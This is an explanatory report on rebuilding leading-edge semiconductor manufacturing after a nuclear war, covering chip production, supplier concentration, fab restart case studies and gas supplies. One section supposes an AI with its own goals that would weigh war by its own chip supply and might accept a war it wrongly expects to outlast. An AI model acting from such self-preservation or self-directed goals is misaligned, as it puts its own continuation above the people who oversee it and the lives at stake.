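# Rebuilding leading-edge semiconductor manufacturing after a global nuclear war

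## How leading-edge chips are made and what a nuclear war could destroy

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a set of electronic circuits on a small piece of silicon. Leading-edge chips belong to the newest generations, which the industry labels 5 nanometres (nm) and below. High-end phones, fast servers and most large AI systems run on them. Only a few companies can make them, and each depends on machines and materials from other companies, sometimes from a single supplier on another continent. A global nuclear war could destroy some of these companies and cut the rest off from one another.

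How long would it take the survivors to make leading-edge chips again, and what could an AI do in the meantime on the chips that already exist? No one has published a study of the whole problem, so the evidence comes from factory accidents, embargoes, the physical limits of the machines, and arguments about AI made for other purposes.

A node, such as 28 nm or 3 nm, is the industry's name for a generation of chip technology. The number no longer measures any one part of the chip, and companies can give similar processes different numbers. Wong and Plummer note in *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* that Intel's 10 nm process roughly equals what TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, the largest contract chipmaker) and Samsung sell as 7 nm. A smaller number still generally means more transistors in the same area.

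### From quartz to a working AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best known are the data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) of the American firm NVIDIA. NVIDIA owns no fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers), so its engineers design the circuit with specialised software and send the files to another company's fab. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. The engineers work from a kit of rules and data that the fab supplies for one particular manufacturing process, so the files are of little use to a fab with a different process until designers rework them.

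The silicon starts as quartz, one of the most common minerals in the Earth's crust. Smelters turn quartz into silicon metal, chemical plants purify the metal into polysilicon, and wafer makers melt the polysilicon and grow a single large crystal from it. They slice the crystal into discs, usually 300 mm across, and polish them. The consultancy SFA Oxford warns that even minor flaws in the crystal can spoil transistors much later in the process.

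The fab also needs photomasks, plates that each hold the pattern for one layer of the chip. A mask begins as a blank, a piece of very flat glass coated with thin films. A machine called a mask writer then draws the pattern, often with an electron beam.

With wafers and masks in hand, the fab builds the chip layer by layer. Grunewald and Phenicie and *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a Taiwanese government report, describe the same basic cycle:

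1. A deposition tool lays a thin film of insulating, conducting or semiconducting material on the wafer.
2. Another tool coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a scanner projects the mask's pattern onto it in ultraviolet light. This is lithography.
3. A developer dissolves part of the resist, and an etching tool removes the film wherever the resist no longer covers it.
4. The fab strips the remaining resist and cleans the wafer.

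Between rounds, other machines shoot atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts, or polish the surface flat for the next layer. The early rounds form the transistors, and later rounds add many layers of copper wiring to connect them.

A 7 nm process has more than 1,000 steps, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing*, by the equipment maker MKS. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for a similar count and for as many as 500 specialised chemicals in some chips. Small error rates compound over so many steps. If each of 1,000 steps independently ruined one chip in a thousand, the yield, or share of chips that work, would be about 37% (0.999 to the power of 1,000). If each step ruined one in ten thousand, the yield would be about 90%. A restarted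 fab would therefore need nearly every step to be close to perfect to reach a useful yield.

Lithography determines the finest detail that a fab can print. Most scanners use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, at wavelengths of 248 or 193 nm, and immersion DUV machines put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nm light from a plasma of laser-heated tin. The OECD's *The chip landscape* treats immersion DUV as necessary at 40 nm and below, and EUV as necessary at 5 nm and below. Wong and Plummer make the weaker claim that EUV makes production at 5 nm much easier, and makes it profitable. If they are right, survivors of a war might be able to make 5 nm chips without EUV, if they accepted costs that no company would accept today.

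Once the last layer is on, probes test each chip on the wafer and a saw cuts the wafer into dies. The GPU die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies joined by vertical wires through the silicon. The memory dies come from different fabs than the GPU die, mostly under different owners. TSMC mounts the GPU and its memory side by side on a base that carries the connections between them, a technique it calls CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). NVIDIA's H100 has six memory stacks around the processor. Technicians then test the finished package at extreme temperatures and voltages, and contract manufacturers such as Taiwan's Hon Hai build it into servers, together with many older-node chips that control power and networking. To produce accelerators, survivors would therefore need a memory fab and an advanced packaging line as well as a logic fab.

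### Who supplies each stage

Published market shares measure different things. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) combines contract chipmakers at every node, old and new, while its *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) covers memory. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gathers figures for most other stages from market trackers and official statistics. Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era* gives one estimate for EUV photoresist, and Tom's Hardware's *JSR builds first Taiwan photoresist plant* gives a slightly lower one, by volume. The figure for mask blanks is a little older than the rest and comes from a market-research summary, QYResearch's *EUV Mask Blanks*.

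| Stage or input | Main suppliers | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | 74% for the top three, 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Silicon metal | Producers in China | 87%, 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu and SUMCO (Japan), three others | 90% for the top five, 2025 | Akimitsu |
| EUV photoresist | Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR, Shin-Etsu (Japan) | 85–90% together | Tom's Hardware; Digital Today |
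| EUV mask blanks | Hoya and AGC (Japan) | About 94% for the top two, 2024 | QYResearch |
| EUV scanners | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Akimitsu |
| All wafer-processing equipment | ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, KLA | 70% for the top five, 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Contract chipmaking, all nodes | TSMC; Samsung; SMIC (China) | 75%; 6%; 5%, third quarter of 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
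| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix; Samsung; Micron | 50%; 33%; 18%, second quarter of 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC | About 90%, 2025 | Akimitsu |

A firm with a high market share can still be replaceable. SK Hynix's share of the HBM market fell from 64% in mid-2025 to 50% a year later because Samsung more than doubled its own share. Three companies know how to make this memory, so survivors could lose one and still have a maker. ASML, which makes EUV scanners, is harder to replace because it is a sole-source supplier, the only firm in the world that makes a needed product to specification. It also relies on sole-source suppliers of its own. According to ASML's *2025 Annual Report*, the company had 5,100 suppliers and more than 44,000 employees, and it sold 535 systems of all kinds that year.

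The Japanese materials firms fall somewhere in between. HOYA's *Review of Operations* describes the company as the primary supplier of mask blanks for leading-edge EUV, and its managers expect that customers may gradually start buying from more than one supplier. Adding suppliers has been slow even in peacetime. After Japan restricted exports of chip materials to South Korea in 2019, Korean firms made more of the general-purpose materials at home. Yet Digital Today reports that their dependence on Japan has grown again with each more advanced process, and that Samsung was still evaluating a Korean EUV mask blank years after the restrictions.

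Two of Akimitsu's findings from peacetime trade apply well to a postwar world. First, an upstream input is usually a tiny part of a product's cost, so a higher price does little harm, but production stops if the input is unavailable. Second, mineral supply is concentrated mostly because of where companies and governments built their plants. China dominates silicon metal, for example, although quartz is found almost everywhere. Survivors elsewhere would have quartz but no smelters, so they would need to build and power them.

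Akimitsu also cites the well-known figure that Taiwan makes 92% of leading-edge logic chips, but his source dates from 2021. Newer OECD data cannot replace that figure because they cover all logic below 20 nm, which includes nodes well behind the leading edge. In this category, Taiwan had capacity for 1.55 million wafers a month in 2025 (converted to 200 mm wafers), the United States 0.84 million and China 0.39 million. A good deal of fairly advanced manufacturing capacity, with staff who know how to run it, is therefore outside Taiwan.

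The kinds of fabs that survive would matter as much as the number. The OECD's database has 48 fabs that can make logic below 20 nm, nearly all of which make nothing else, and 244 that can make logic at 20 nm and above. The OECD points out that fabs built for power or analog chips cannot switch to logic or memory. Even two processes at the same node are not interchangeable.

### How a nuclear war harms industry

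Blast and fire would wreck plants near the explosions. Farther away, shocks too weak to bring down a wall would still disable scanners and cleanrooms. A warhead that explodes high above the atmosphere also creates an electromagnetic pulse, which sends surges through long power lines and can damage electronics across a large region, though it is uncertain how much equipment would fail. Explosions near the ground lift radioactive dust that comes down as fallout. Fallout can keep workers away from a site for days or years, depending on the dose, and could contaminate the air, water and materials that a fab uses.

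A nuclear war would also harm countries that no warhead hits. Soot from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, dim the sunlight and cool the climate for years. Scientists disagree about how much soot would get that high, and therefore about how cold it would become. Failed harvests would pull labour and fuel into growing food. Many engineers and technicians would die. Trade would shrink or stop for lack of ships, ports, fuel and any trusted way to pay. The end of trade might be enough by itself to stop chipmaking, since even a fab in an untouched city would halt when its stock of photoresist ran out.

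### Four scenarios

The sites a war would destroy depend on who fights it and what they target. The patterns of damage in the four scenarios below are assumptions, not predictions.

| Scenario | Still standing | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-cut case | Fabs, toolmakers and specialists | Trade and many suppliers |
| Toolmaker-loss case | Some fabs with EUV scanners | ASML, or one of its sole-source suppliers |
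| Plant-loss case | Older fabs and many specialists | Leading-edge fabs and EUV toolmaking |
| Specialist-loss case | Older fabs | Leading-edge fabs, EUV toolmaking and most specialists, who are dead or scattered |

In the supply-cut case, survivors mainly have to restart plants and find new sources of materials. In the toolmaker-loss case, nobody can build more scanners, so survivors can print leading-edge chips only for as long as they keep the existing ones working. Losing a single optics plant could be enough to turn the first case into the second.

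In the plant-loss case, survivors have to start from older DUV lines and recreate both the factories and the machines inside them. In the specialist-loss case, most of the people who could show them how are gone. Wong and Plummer stress that firms learn over years to develop a production process and sustain it through tacit knowledge, skill that people gain through practice and that documents do not fully record.

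A real war could easily affect regions differently, leaving one short of materials and another with nothing newer than a 1990s fab. For the question about AI, we also have to assume in every case that some data centres survive with power and working chips.

### Why an AI would have a stake in the answer

AI systems run on chips, which fail with age. After a nuclear war, an AI would depend on a shrinking stock of accelerators until someone made new ones, and on power, cooling and repairs that people now provide. If the stock ran out before production resumed, the AI would stop running. An AI with its own goals for the period after a war would therefore have a practical reason to avoid the war and to keep human industry going.

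That reason would weaken if the AI could run for a very long time on few chips, or if AI and robots could rebuild the industry without people. The AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the term self-sufficient AI for systems that could maintain and expand themselves with no human labour, and leading-edge chips are among the hardest things such systems would have to learn to make. Better software could also weaken the reason, because it might make an AI more capable on a fixed or even shrinking stock of hardware. The reason also depends on the AI judging its own dependence correctly. An AI that expected new chips in five years, when they would actually take thirty, could accept a war that it would not outlast.

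## Restarting a stopped or damaged chip factory

NXP, a Dutch maker of chips for cars and industry, runs two fabs in Austin, Texas. Shutting one down for planned maintenance takes about a week, and restarting it takes another two. In February 2021, a winter storm cut off electricity, natural gas and water to both fabs with little warning, and by mid-March staff had resumed only initial operations. After a nuclear war, in the supply-cut case, where plants and specialists survive but trade does not, staff would have to do the same work with much less help.

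Crews restart a factory in a fixed order. They first make the gases safe, check the structure, and restore power, ultrapure water and filtered air. They then recalibrate the tools one at a time, run test wafers and start production. A mistake in an early step can go unnoticed for weeks, until finished chips fail their tests.

### Gases and structure

The gas systems must be made safe first because a leak can kill the people needed for the rest of the restart. Fabs use large amounts of hydrogen, as well as silane, which catches fire on contact with air, and arsine and phosphine, which are poisonous at very low concentrations. Before a full crew returns, a small team has to close the cylinders, flush the pipes with nitrogen, and confirm that the leak detectors, extraction fans and exhaust scrubbers work. Without working detectors, a leak may go unnoticed until it causes a fire or someone passes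 out. At NXP, backup generators ran the safety systems through the storm while about 20 people stayed at each fab day and night. Once the utilities returned, testing the air for gases took several more days.

Gas accidents and fires happen even in running plants with full safety crews. In October 2026 the neck of a gas cylinder exploded as it came off a truck at Intel's Fab 28 in Kiryat Gat, Israel, killing two workers (Globes, *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel*, 2026). Less than a week later, monitors at the same site detected a suspected leak of nitrogen trifluoride, a toxic gas used to clean chambers, and managers reportedly told employees to shelter in place (CTech, *Intel plant reports suspected gas leak*, 2026). In June 2026 a fire forced thousands of workers to leave SK Hynix's memory campus in Cheongju, South Korea, the second fire there in less than two weeks (Tsai, *Second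 fire in less than two weeks*, 2026). A postwar restart would probably be more dangerous than normal running, because crews would open pipes without being sure what was still in them.

Engineers then check the building. An earthquake can bring down the cleanroom ceiling, which holds the air filters, and contaminate the room, according to a Taiwanese university's account on Publicnow. After Taiwan's 1999 earthquake, industry observers found that few contract chipmakers had bolted their machines to the floor, so the machines could slide or topple, according to Semiconductor Digest. The shock from a distant nuclear explosion would probably damage the same weak points. A cracked floor is harder to spot because it may still support a scanner while passing vibration to it, and the only sign may be printed layers that do not line up.

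### Why power must be steady

A voltage sag is a drop in supply voltage that lasts from a few hundredths of a second to a few seconds, usually because lightning or a short circuit has hit another part of the network. A sag that makes house lights flicker also releases the electromagnets that hold switches closed in a fab, and motor drives cut out to avoid damage. If a vacuum pump stops, gas and dust can flow back into the chamber it was emptying. In an etching tool, the plasma goes out and particles floating in it drop onto the wafer. A furnace may hold a hundred or more wafers at a set temperature for hours, and an interruption changes how thick a film grows or how far atoms spread into the silicon. Staff can rarely repeat such a step, so they scrap the batch. Wafers waiting between steps can also spoil, because some freshly exposed surfaces must go into the next tool within hours.

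Toolmakers protect against short voltage sags by following SEMI F47, a standard from the industry association SEMI. Almost all fabs now require it, according to Nguyen's *SEMI F47*. A compliant tool keeps running when the voltage falls to half its normal level for 0.2 seconds, according to PV Tech, and through shallower sags of up to a second. This is enough for most faults on a healthy grid, but it doesn't keep tools running through an outage.

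F47 requires testing for voltage sags on one or two of a fab's three power lines, but not on all three at once. In *SEMI Voltage Sag Immunity Task Force Workshop held at SEMICON West*, Stephens reported in December 2025 that three-line sags cause up to 20% of the incidents that stop tools. Survivors' tools would often be exposed to these sags, because starting one large motor or losing one generator on a small, isolated grid lowers the voltage on all three lines together. Stephens also warned that tools certified by the easier of two permitted test methods can still trip in real sags. His task force planned to put a revision to a vote in March 2026.

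Managers may keep an undamaged factory shut rather than run it on unreliable power. After the March 2011 earthquake in Japan, Renesas, a maker of chips for cars and industry, found no damage at its Tsuruoka factory but halted the startup because the area was subject to planned blackouts.

A large modern fab typically needs about 100 megawatts day and night, and the biggest leading-edge sites need several hundred, though companies rarely publish figures for single fabs. One EUV scanner uses about a megawatt. Fans, chillers, pumps and the water plant often account for close to half of the total, and most of this equipment has to run even when the fab makes few wafers. Survivors would therefore need tens of megawatts to make even a small number of chips.

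Diesel generators could not power a 100 MW fab for long, because it uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. At about 0.25 litres per kilowatt-hour, the generators would burn 600,000 litres of fuel daily, or 20 full road tankers. NXP's backup generators carried a much smaller load because they only kept chemicals and safety systems stable while production stopped. A hydroelectric station would suit a fab better, since it needs no fuel and many stations produce well over 100 MW. Gas turbines could also work if a gas field and its pipeline had survived.

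Operators would need spare generators already running, so that one could fail without shutting down the others, and batteries to supply power during interruptions. Supplying 100 MW for 13 minutes takes about 22 megawatt-hours of storage, which is small for a grid battery today. In advice to solar-cell factories, PV Tech argues that conditioning a whole plant's power supply is uneconomical. Survivors might still choose to do it, because they could take batteries from a solar farm but could not buy new tools.

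### Water and air

Fabs rinse wafers repeatedly, so any impurity in the water reaches every chip. Ultrapure water has almost no salts, organic matter, dissolved gas, bacteria or particles, and the largest fabs use tens of thousands of cubic metres a day. When the flow stops, bacteria grow on the pipe walls, and crews have to sterilise and flush the whole loop. Leftover salts make water conduct electricity, so a meter detects them at once, but it largely misses bacteria and silica, which later leave specks and residue on the wafers. Traces of metal can get into the silicon and make transistors leak current, and staff may not notice until they test finished chips.

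The fab also needs ordinary water to purify. During the Texas freeze, Samsung's Austin fab was short of both water and power, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung's US Austin Factory Restart to Take at Least One More Week*.

The air must be kept at a very steady temperature as well as clean. NXP keeps its cleanrooms within one degree of their target. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million per degree Celsius, so a 300 mm wafer that is one degree too warm is about 780 nm too wide. Scanners keep the wafer at a steadier temperature than the room and can correct for uniform expansion. But leading-edge layers must line up to within a few nanometres, and drift in the room's temperature soon uses up that margin.

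The nearest evidence on soot damage is a fire in March 2021 at Renesas' Naka factory, north-east of Tokyo. The fire burned about 600 square metres, or 5% of the cleanroom on one floor, and damaged the pure-water and air-conditioning equipment, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 3* (2021). Crews cleaned the floor, the space under it, the walls and the space above the ceiling, and replaced the ceiling filters. The cleanroom was running again after three weeks, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021).

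After a nuclear war, smoke would more often come in from outside. Fabs recirculate most of their air, but they have to draw in outside air to replace what they vent with the toxic exhaust. Suppose a large fab takes in a million cubic metres of outside air an hour through 300 intake filters, and smoke from burning cities puts 500 micrograms of soot in each cubic metre. The filters would catch about 12 kilograms a day, or 40 grams each. If a filter clogs at around 300 grams, staff would have to replace the set about every week. At a tenth of that smoke level, a set would last more than two months. Staff would have some warning, because the pressure across the filters rises and the airflow falls as they clog.

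Smoke also contains acidic and organic vapours, which pass straight through particle filters. Stopping them takes activated carbon or similar materials, which wear out as well. The worst of this would probably last weeks, since the soot that cools the climate for years stays high in the stratosphere. A fab with a poor stock of filters could simply keep its intakes closed and wait. (Fallout in the same air is a separate problem.)

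### Tools, test wafers and production

Each NXP fab has just under 1,000 processing tools. Technicians powered up each one, looked for physical damage, and measured particles inside it as small as about a thousandth of the width of a hair. Powering up the tools took many days, and confirming that they were ready for production took several more.

The measuring instruments have to be restored first, because without them nobody can tell whether any other tool is working correctly. An uncalibrated deposition or etching tool leaves films that are too thick, too thin or uneven, and a scanner out of adjustment prints blurred or misplaced patterns. Scanners are also slow to restore because the maker's engineers have to help calibrate them, according to industry insiders quoted in Wccftech's *TSMC Keeps 2024 Revenue Guidance Unchanged After Taiwan Earthquake*.

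Test wafers reveal faults that the tool checks miss. Without them, a company could fill the line with wafers that all share one fault. Staff first send blank wafers through single tools and count the particles they pick up. Then they run patterned wafers through the whole process and test the circuits electrically. When Renesas restarted its Naka factory after the 2011 earthquake, it began test production on its two lines on 23 and 25 April and mass production on 1 and 6 June (Renesas, 2011). It spent about six weeks confirming that quality and reliability matched their old levels.

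An advanced wafer spends around three months in the fab, so a production line that has lost all its wafers will ship nothing new for about that long, even after a perfect restart.

### How long real fabs took to recover

The Yokkaichi complex in Japan, which makes flash memory for Toshiba Memory (now Kioxia) and its American partner Western Digital, lost power for 13 minutes on 15 June 2019. The outage affected both the building systems and the process tools, and Western Digital (2019) expected to lose about 6 exabytes of flash. Shilov (2019), in *Western Digital*, put the lost flash at about half of the company's quarterly supply and the total cost of the outage at up to $339 million. All five fabs stopped, and some had not returned to normal two weeks later, according to TrendForce's *Toshiba Recovering Slower Than Expected from the Power Outage* (2019).

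Samsung's Austin fab shut down in the same freeze as NXP's. Data Center Dynamics reported that the stoppage affected about 71,000 wafers and cost 300 to 400 billion won ($270–360 million). The fab returned to 90% of capacity at the end of March, according to SamMobile (2021).

After the 1999 earthquake, TSMC's fabs had no grid electricity, but their buildings, ventilation, water and internal power systems were intact, TSMC (1999) announced the same day. The fabs kept their power in the April 2024 earthquake. More than 70% of the tools were running again within ten hours, and the EUV machines were undamaged, according to Chen and Lin. TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024) reports that all the fabs were back to normal within three days.

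The explosion at Intel's Fab 28 is the largest recent case. Globes calls it the worst documented damage at any Intel factory. Intel expects to lose about $600 million in revenue over two quarters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown*. At the end of October, Intel's staff were still working out which wafers on the production line they could use.

| Fab | Cause | Reported loss | Recovery | Source |
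|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taiwan, 1999 | Earthquake; full power back on day 5 | No figure | 90% of wafer production on day 8 | Semiconductor Digest |
| Renesas Naka, 2011 | Earthquake; power lost | No figure | Mass production after 12 weeks; normal shipments expected after almost 7 months | Renesas |
| Yokkaichi, 2019 | Power cut of 13 minutes | About 6 exabytes (Western Digital's share) | Nearly all equipment after 6½ weeks | Shilov |
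| Samsung Austin, 2021 | Days without enough power and water | 71,000 wafers affected | 90% of capacity after about 6 weeks | SamMobile |
| Renesas Naka, 2021 | Fire of 5½ hours | About a quarter of wafers in process | Restart after 4 weeks; full production after 14 | Renesas |
| TSMC, Taiwan, 2024 | Earthquake; no power cut | NT$3 billion after insurance | All fabs within 3 days | TrendForce |
| Intel Fab 28, 2026 | Gas-cylinder explosion | About $600 million in revenue over two quarters | Closed for 2 weeks; restart expected around 1 November | Tom's Hardware (loss); Globes (recovery) |

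The recovery times are not strictly comparable, because some companies counted running tools and others counted wafers or shipments. Still, the length of the original disruption is a poor guide to recovery time. Yokkaichi took over six weeks to recover, although it had no earthquake or fire. In 2024 a magnitude 7.2 earthquake stopped TSMC for three days at most, probably in large part because the power stayed on. The size of an earthquake is also a poor guide to financial losses. TSMC lost NT$5.3 billion to the earthquakes of January 2025, more than in 2024, although the company found no structural damage. The main shock was weaker than the 2024 earthquake, but its epicentre was closer to TSMC's fabs in southern Taiwan.

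The second Naka case shows that a small amount of damage can stop a production line. The fire at first seemed to have destroyed 11 tools, about 2% of the tools in the building. The floor above was undamaged, but wafers had to pass through both floors, so nothing could leave the plant. Inspectors later found 12 more affected tools. Renesas hoped to ship at the full rate about 100 days after the fire if every replacement tool arrived by the end of April, but it warned that some might not arrive until after June (Renesas, *UPDATE 4*, 2021). Full production resumed on 24 June, and the company then expected shipments to return to normal around the third week of July (Renesas, *UPDATE 10*, 2021).

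All of these recoveries took place inside a working economy. As many as 1,600 people a day from toolmakers, materials suppliers, builders and other firms helped to clean and repair Naka in 2021, and more than 2,000 outside workers had gone there in 2011, according to Renesas (2011). Samsung planned to fly its own and its partners' engineers from South Korea to Austin, according to *Samsung making efforts to restart its Austin chip plant* (Shaik, 2021). If 1,600 people had worked at Naka every day for the three weeks until the cleanroom reopened in 2021, they would have put in about 34,000 days of work. The true figure is lower, since 1,600 was the peak. If it was half that total, a crew of 100 would need almost six months to do the same work.

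The 2011 shutdown of Renesas's Naka factory comes closest to postwar conditions. The earthquake severely damaged a nearby substation, Renesas reported, and staff could not properly assess the cleanroom until electricity returned. But the rest of Japan could send people, parts and eventually power, and other factories took over some of the production. Suppliers may also need time to restart their own plants. In July 2026, a fire hit the wafer maker GlobalWafers' plant in Novara, Italy. Eight weeks later the plant had only partly reopened, which was slightly ahead of schedule (Chen 2026, *GlobalWafers partially resumes Italy plant, restarts EPI production*).

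None of these cases involved an EUV fab that lost power for long. Samsung's Austin plant made chips at 14 nm and older, Fab 28 is a 10 nm plant, and TSMC's EUV machines had power throughout the 2024 earthquake. Six weeks to three months is therefore a reasonable guide for an older fab with full support, but probably too short for a leading-edge one.

### A fab left cold for months or years

Shortages of food or fuel, or fallout, might keep survivors away from a fab for a long time. The Texas freeze showed on a small scale the damage that cold could do in the meantime. Within about two weeks, it had cracked a cast-iron valve at NXP and burst copper pipes in the air handlers, which the builders had expected to last as long as the fab. Crews cut out the broken units, opened the roof, and lowered in new ones with a 350-ton crane. In the colder climate after a nuclear war, any undrained fab could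 suffer similar damage in its first winter.

No company appears to have restarted an advanced fab after years without heat or power, so the longer-term damage must be inferred from how the materials behave. Moisture probably does the most harm. Etching leaves traces of chlorine and bromine in chambers and pipes, and damp air turns them into acids that corrode the metal. The corroded surfaces then shed flakes onto wafers. Water also condenses on the machines' circuit boards when warm spring air reaches cold equipment.

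Vacuum chambers slowly leak until they fill with air, and their walls take up water that crews later have to bake out, often over days. Rubber seals stiffen, and powder left in pumps can jam them. Lenses in scanners normally sit in a flow of very clean gas, and without it a film can settle on the glass. Some older tools keep their settings in memory that depends on a small battery, so after several years without power a machine may be sound but have no calibration data. Copying those settings and the process recipes would be one of the most useful things staff could do before they left.

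The trade in used equipment gives some reason for optimism. In 2009 Texas Instruments bought tools from the Virginia fab of Qimonda, a bankrupt memory maker, and used them to equip its own fab in Texas. But technicians normally clean, dry and seal tools before such a move, and nobody would have done this in a fab abandoned in an emergency.

If 5% of a fab's 1,000 tools never worked again, it would lose 50 tools, more than twice as many as the Naka fire affected, and nobody would be selling replacements. Fabs own several copies of most tools, so technicians could strip some for parts to repair the others and accept lower output. They could not do this for a tool the fab had only one of, and a single missing process step would stop the whole line.

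A small crew could prevent much of this decay if they were able to stay. They would have to drain the water, flush the chambers and gas lines with dry nitrogen, and keep the building dry and above freezing, which takes far less power than production. NXP's planned shutdowns suggest the preparation alone takes about a week, so a crew that waited until the power failed would probably be too late to do it properly.

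## Replacing specialty gases, pure chemicals and silicon wafers

A restarted fab would soon need more supplies. Chipmaking takes about 4,000 materials and chemicals, according to a count quoted by Asia Economy, and the fab uses up most of them. Nitrogen, which it needs in the largest volume, usually comes from an air-separation plant next door. Many of the others come from a few plants overseas, because few companies can make them pure enough.

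Chemists measure very small impurities in parts per billion (ppb) and parts per trillion (ppt). In an Olympic swimming pool, 1 ppb of salt would be 2.5 grams, about half a teaspoon, and 1 ppt would be 2.5 milligrams, a few dozen grains. Suppliers of gases and silicon count nines instead. A "five nines" gas is 99.999% pure, so up to 10 parts per million can be something else. Leading-edge fabs typically want less than about 10 ppt of each metal in the acids and solvents that touch a wafer. In the 1990s about 1 ppb was good enough, so survivors making older chips could tolerate roughly a hundred times more metal. (Fallout adds a separate need for materials that are low in radioactivity.)

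The table's stock range for neon comes from *Rare Gases (Krypton, Neon, Xenon)* (2022), a briefing by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and the range for helium comes from the Tom's Hardware article *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. The other stock figures are rough estimates for a fab at normal output.

| Input | Use | Typical purity | Main makers | Stocks | Building a substitute plant |
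|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | DUV lasers | 99.999% | China, Ukraine, US, EU | 1–12 months | Moderate, if a large air separator survives |
| Helium | Cooling wafers, finding leaks | 99.999% or better | US, Qatar, Russia, Algeria | 6 weeks to several months | Very hard without a suitable gas field |
| Hydrogen | Protecting EUV mirrors, heat treatment | 99.9999% or better | Gas companies in most regions | Days to weeks | Fairly easy |
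| Fluorinated gases | Etching, cleaning chambers | 99.99% or better | South Korea, Japan, China, US | 1–3 months | Hard |
| Hydrofluoric acid | Removing oxide, cleaning | Under 10 ppt of each metal | Japan, South Korea, China | 1–3 months | Moderate to hard |
| Solvents | Drying wafers, thinning resist | Under 10–100 ppt of each metal | Taiwan, Japan, Germany, US | 1–2 months | Moderate |
| EUV photoresist | Lithography | Under 1 ppb of each metal | Japan | 3–12 months, then it expires | Very hard |
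| High-purity quartz | Crucibles for molten silicon | Under about 20 parts per million in total | US, Norway | Several months | Moderate to hard |
| Polysilicon | Raw material for wafers | Eleven nines | Germany, US, Japan | Several months | Hard |
| Wafers | Base of every chip | As polysilicon, and extremely flat | Japan, Taiwan, Germany, South Korea | 1–3 months | Hard |
| EUV mask blanks | New masks | Almost no defects above 20–30 nm | Japan | Months; finished masks last years | Very hard |

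### Neon and the war in Ukraine

Neon makes up about 95% of the gas in the lasers of DUV scanners. EUV scanners make their light without it, but leading-edge fabs still print most of their layers with DUV. According to the Royal Society of Chemistry, only a few companies can make neon pure enough for these lasers.

All neon comes from air, which is 0.0018% neon. An air-separation unit chills air until it turns liquid, then boils off the gases one by one. JRC estimates that a unit has to make more than 1,000 tonnes of oxygen a day before collecting the rare gases is profitable, and most units of that size stand beside steelworks. Fewer than 20 plants worldwide purify the crude neon.

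Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, made 45–54% of all chip-grade neon, according to TechCentral's *Neon gas crisis threatens world's chip supplies* (2022). Both stopped within weeks of Russia's invasion in February 2022. SPIE's *Noble gases and the shock of war* reports that the price of neon in China rose tenfold in March. South Korean importers paid 4.5 times as much in April as in March. Yet no major chipmaker reported stopping production for lack of neon.

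Neon prices jumped when Russia took Crimea in 2014, though sources disagree widely about how far. DeCarlo and Goodman (2022), in *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors*, cite a rise of over 600%, while SPIE gives 60%. The Ukrainian export records that DeCarlo and Goodman reproduce show a rise between these two figures, with the average price of rare gases going from $51 a cubic metre in 2014 to $174 in 2015, then falling to $67 by 2017. Some chipmakers found other suppliers afterwards, and in Asia Economy's *Despite the Russia-Ukraine Conflict, the Impact on Korean Semiconductors is 'Minimal'*, people in the Korean industry credit that experience for their calm in 2022.

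SK Hynix arranged for neon to be produced in South Korea. The steelmaker POSCO collected it with its existing air separators, and the gas company TEMC purified it. By October 2022 this source met 40% of SK Hynix's neon needs, according to Han, in *SK Hynix Achieves Domestic Production of Essential Semiconductor Material 'Neon Gas'*. Laser makers cut neon use by 25 to 70% by changing software and procedures. Recycling took longer, and SK Hynix and TEMC did not announce a system until April 2024. It recovered 72.7% of the neon from used laser gas, and KED Global's *SK Hynix, TEMC develop industry's first neon gas recycling technology* (2024) describes it as the industry's first.

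Survivors could probably repeat much of this. An air separator at JRC's threshold takes in about 3.3 million cubic metres of air a day, containing about 60 cubic metres of neon, or 22,000 a year. JRC gives the same annual capacity for South Korea's first neon plant and puts it at 16% of the country's demand. One surviving steelworks could therefore supply several fabs, and recycling at SK Hynix's rate would make the gas last almost four times as long. The air separator could run without the steelworks making steel, but it would need 10 to 20 megawatts of power.

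Time is a bigger problem than quantity. Adding neon capacity takes one to three years, according to JRC, and a chipmaker takes 3 to 18 months to approve a new source, according to DeCarlo and Goodman. Survivors might shorten the approval by testing the gas in one laser, at the risk of ruining a laser they could not replace.

### Helium and the war with Iran

In many vacuum tools, helium flows behind the wafer and carries away its heat. Technicians also use it to find leaks, since its atoms pass through holes that stop other gases. Surya Iyer, president of the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor, says that 40–50% of the machines in a fab use helium and that all the equipment would stop without it, according to the Chinese news service 财联社 (*美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍*, "Helium prices have tripled since the US–Iran conflict", 2026).

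Helium comes mainly from certain natural-gas fields, and Qatar supplied about a third of the world's total. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iranian strikes damaged Qatar's plant at Ras Laffan, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked exports. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* that Taiwan got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar the year before. South Korea had got 64.7% of its helium from Qatar.

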